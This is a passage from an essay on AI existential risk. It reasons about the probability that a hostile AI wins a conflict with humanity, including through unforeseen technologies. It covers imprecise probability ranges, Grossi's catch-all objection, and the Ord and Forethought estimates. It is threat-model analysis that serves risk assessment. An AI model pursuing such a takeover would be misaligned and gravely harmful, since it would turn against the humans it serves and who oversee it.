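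*The Precipice revisited* (Ord, 2024) updates four of the dangers: climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI. It gives no new figure for the unforeseen ones. Such a figure would be hard to revise, because nobody can measure a danger they haven't identified. Ord could lower his estimate for climate change because scientists had learned more about it. When he wrote *The Precipice*, they thought that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would probably warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. They have since narrowed this to 2.5 to 4°C, which makes extreme warming less likely.

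*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the 2025 Forethought paper, gives no probability for unknown technologies, though it says that technologies nobody has imagined "might be most of them". It describes a scenario in which the scientific progress of the century after 1925 is squeezed into ten years, and argues that even someone trying hard in 1925 could not have foreseen many of the resulting problems. That is a good reason to expect surprises, but most surprises are not decisive weapons. Even if nine out of ten new technologies were unforeseen, the unforeseen ones might all be medicines, materials and entertainments. The paper recommends improving how governments make decisions in general, which would help whatever the surprises turned out to be.

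### Using a range instead of a number

A person who finds any single value of u arbitrary can use imprecise probabilities, which represent a belief by a set of probabilities instead of one. Someone might accept every value of u from 0.1 to 0.6 as reasonable and decline to choose among them. If the named routes have a probability of 0.2, the chance that the AI wins lies between 0.28 and 0.68.

A range can still guide a decision. Suppose, for simplicity, that a conflict is certain and that some precaution would prevent defeat. If the precaution would do a tenth as much harm as defeat, it is worth taking whenever the chance of losing is above 0.1. Every value in the range is above 0.1, so the person should take it, and the named routes alone would justify doing so. If the precaution would do half as much harm as defeat, the threshold is 0.5. Some values in the range are above that and some are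 below, so the person needs a further rule. They might prepare for the worst value in the range, or wait for more evidence if waiting would do little harm. Someone with a single figure of 0.48 would decline the precaution and someone with 0.52 would take it, although neither has good grounds for being so exact.

Grossi doubts that there is a sensible basis even for a range of probabilities. In the four-protection model, the catch-all stands for unknown ways to survive. Adding one such way, with a 50 per cent chance of working, cuts the chance of destruction from about 6 per cent to 3 per cent, and adding four cuts it to 0.4 per cent. Unknown weapons have the opposite effect. One weapon with an even chance of working gives the AI a 50 per cent chance of success, and four independent ones give it 94 per cent. Since nobody knows how many unknown protections or weapons there are, Grossi concludes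 that people can state the risk only as a figure that depends on what they assume about the catch-all.

This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats ignorance as a 50 per cent chance. But a person who refuses to set any limits, and lets u range from just above 0 to just below 1, can barely learn from evidence. Some values in that range start so close to 0 or 1 that no observation moves them much. To learn more, the person has to exclude the most extreme values, which takes an argument about physics, experiments or defences. The known difficulty of building new devices is a reason to exclude values very close to 1, and AI systems' discoveries so far and the frequency with which past inventions have surprised people are reasons to exclude values very close to 0.

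A range also makes the strong form of the argument harder to defend. Someone who says that humanity would almost certainly lose has to show that even the lowest reasonable value of u is high. If named routes give the AI a 0.2 chance of winning, a 95 per cent chance of human defeat requires every value in the range to be at least 0.94. The modest form requires only that the lowest value be large enough to matter, and even at u = 0.1, unnamed technologies add 8 percentage points to the AI's chance of winning.
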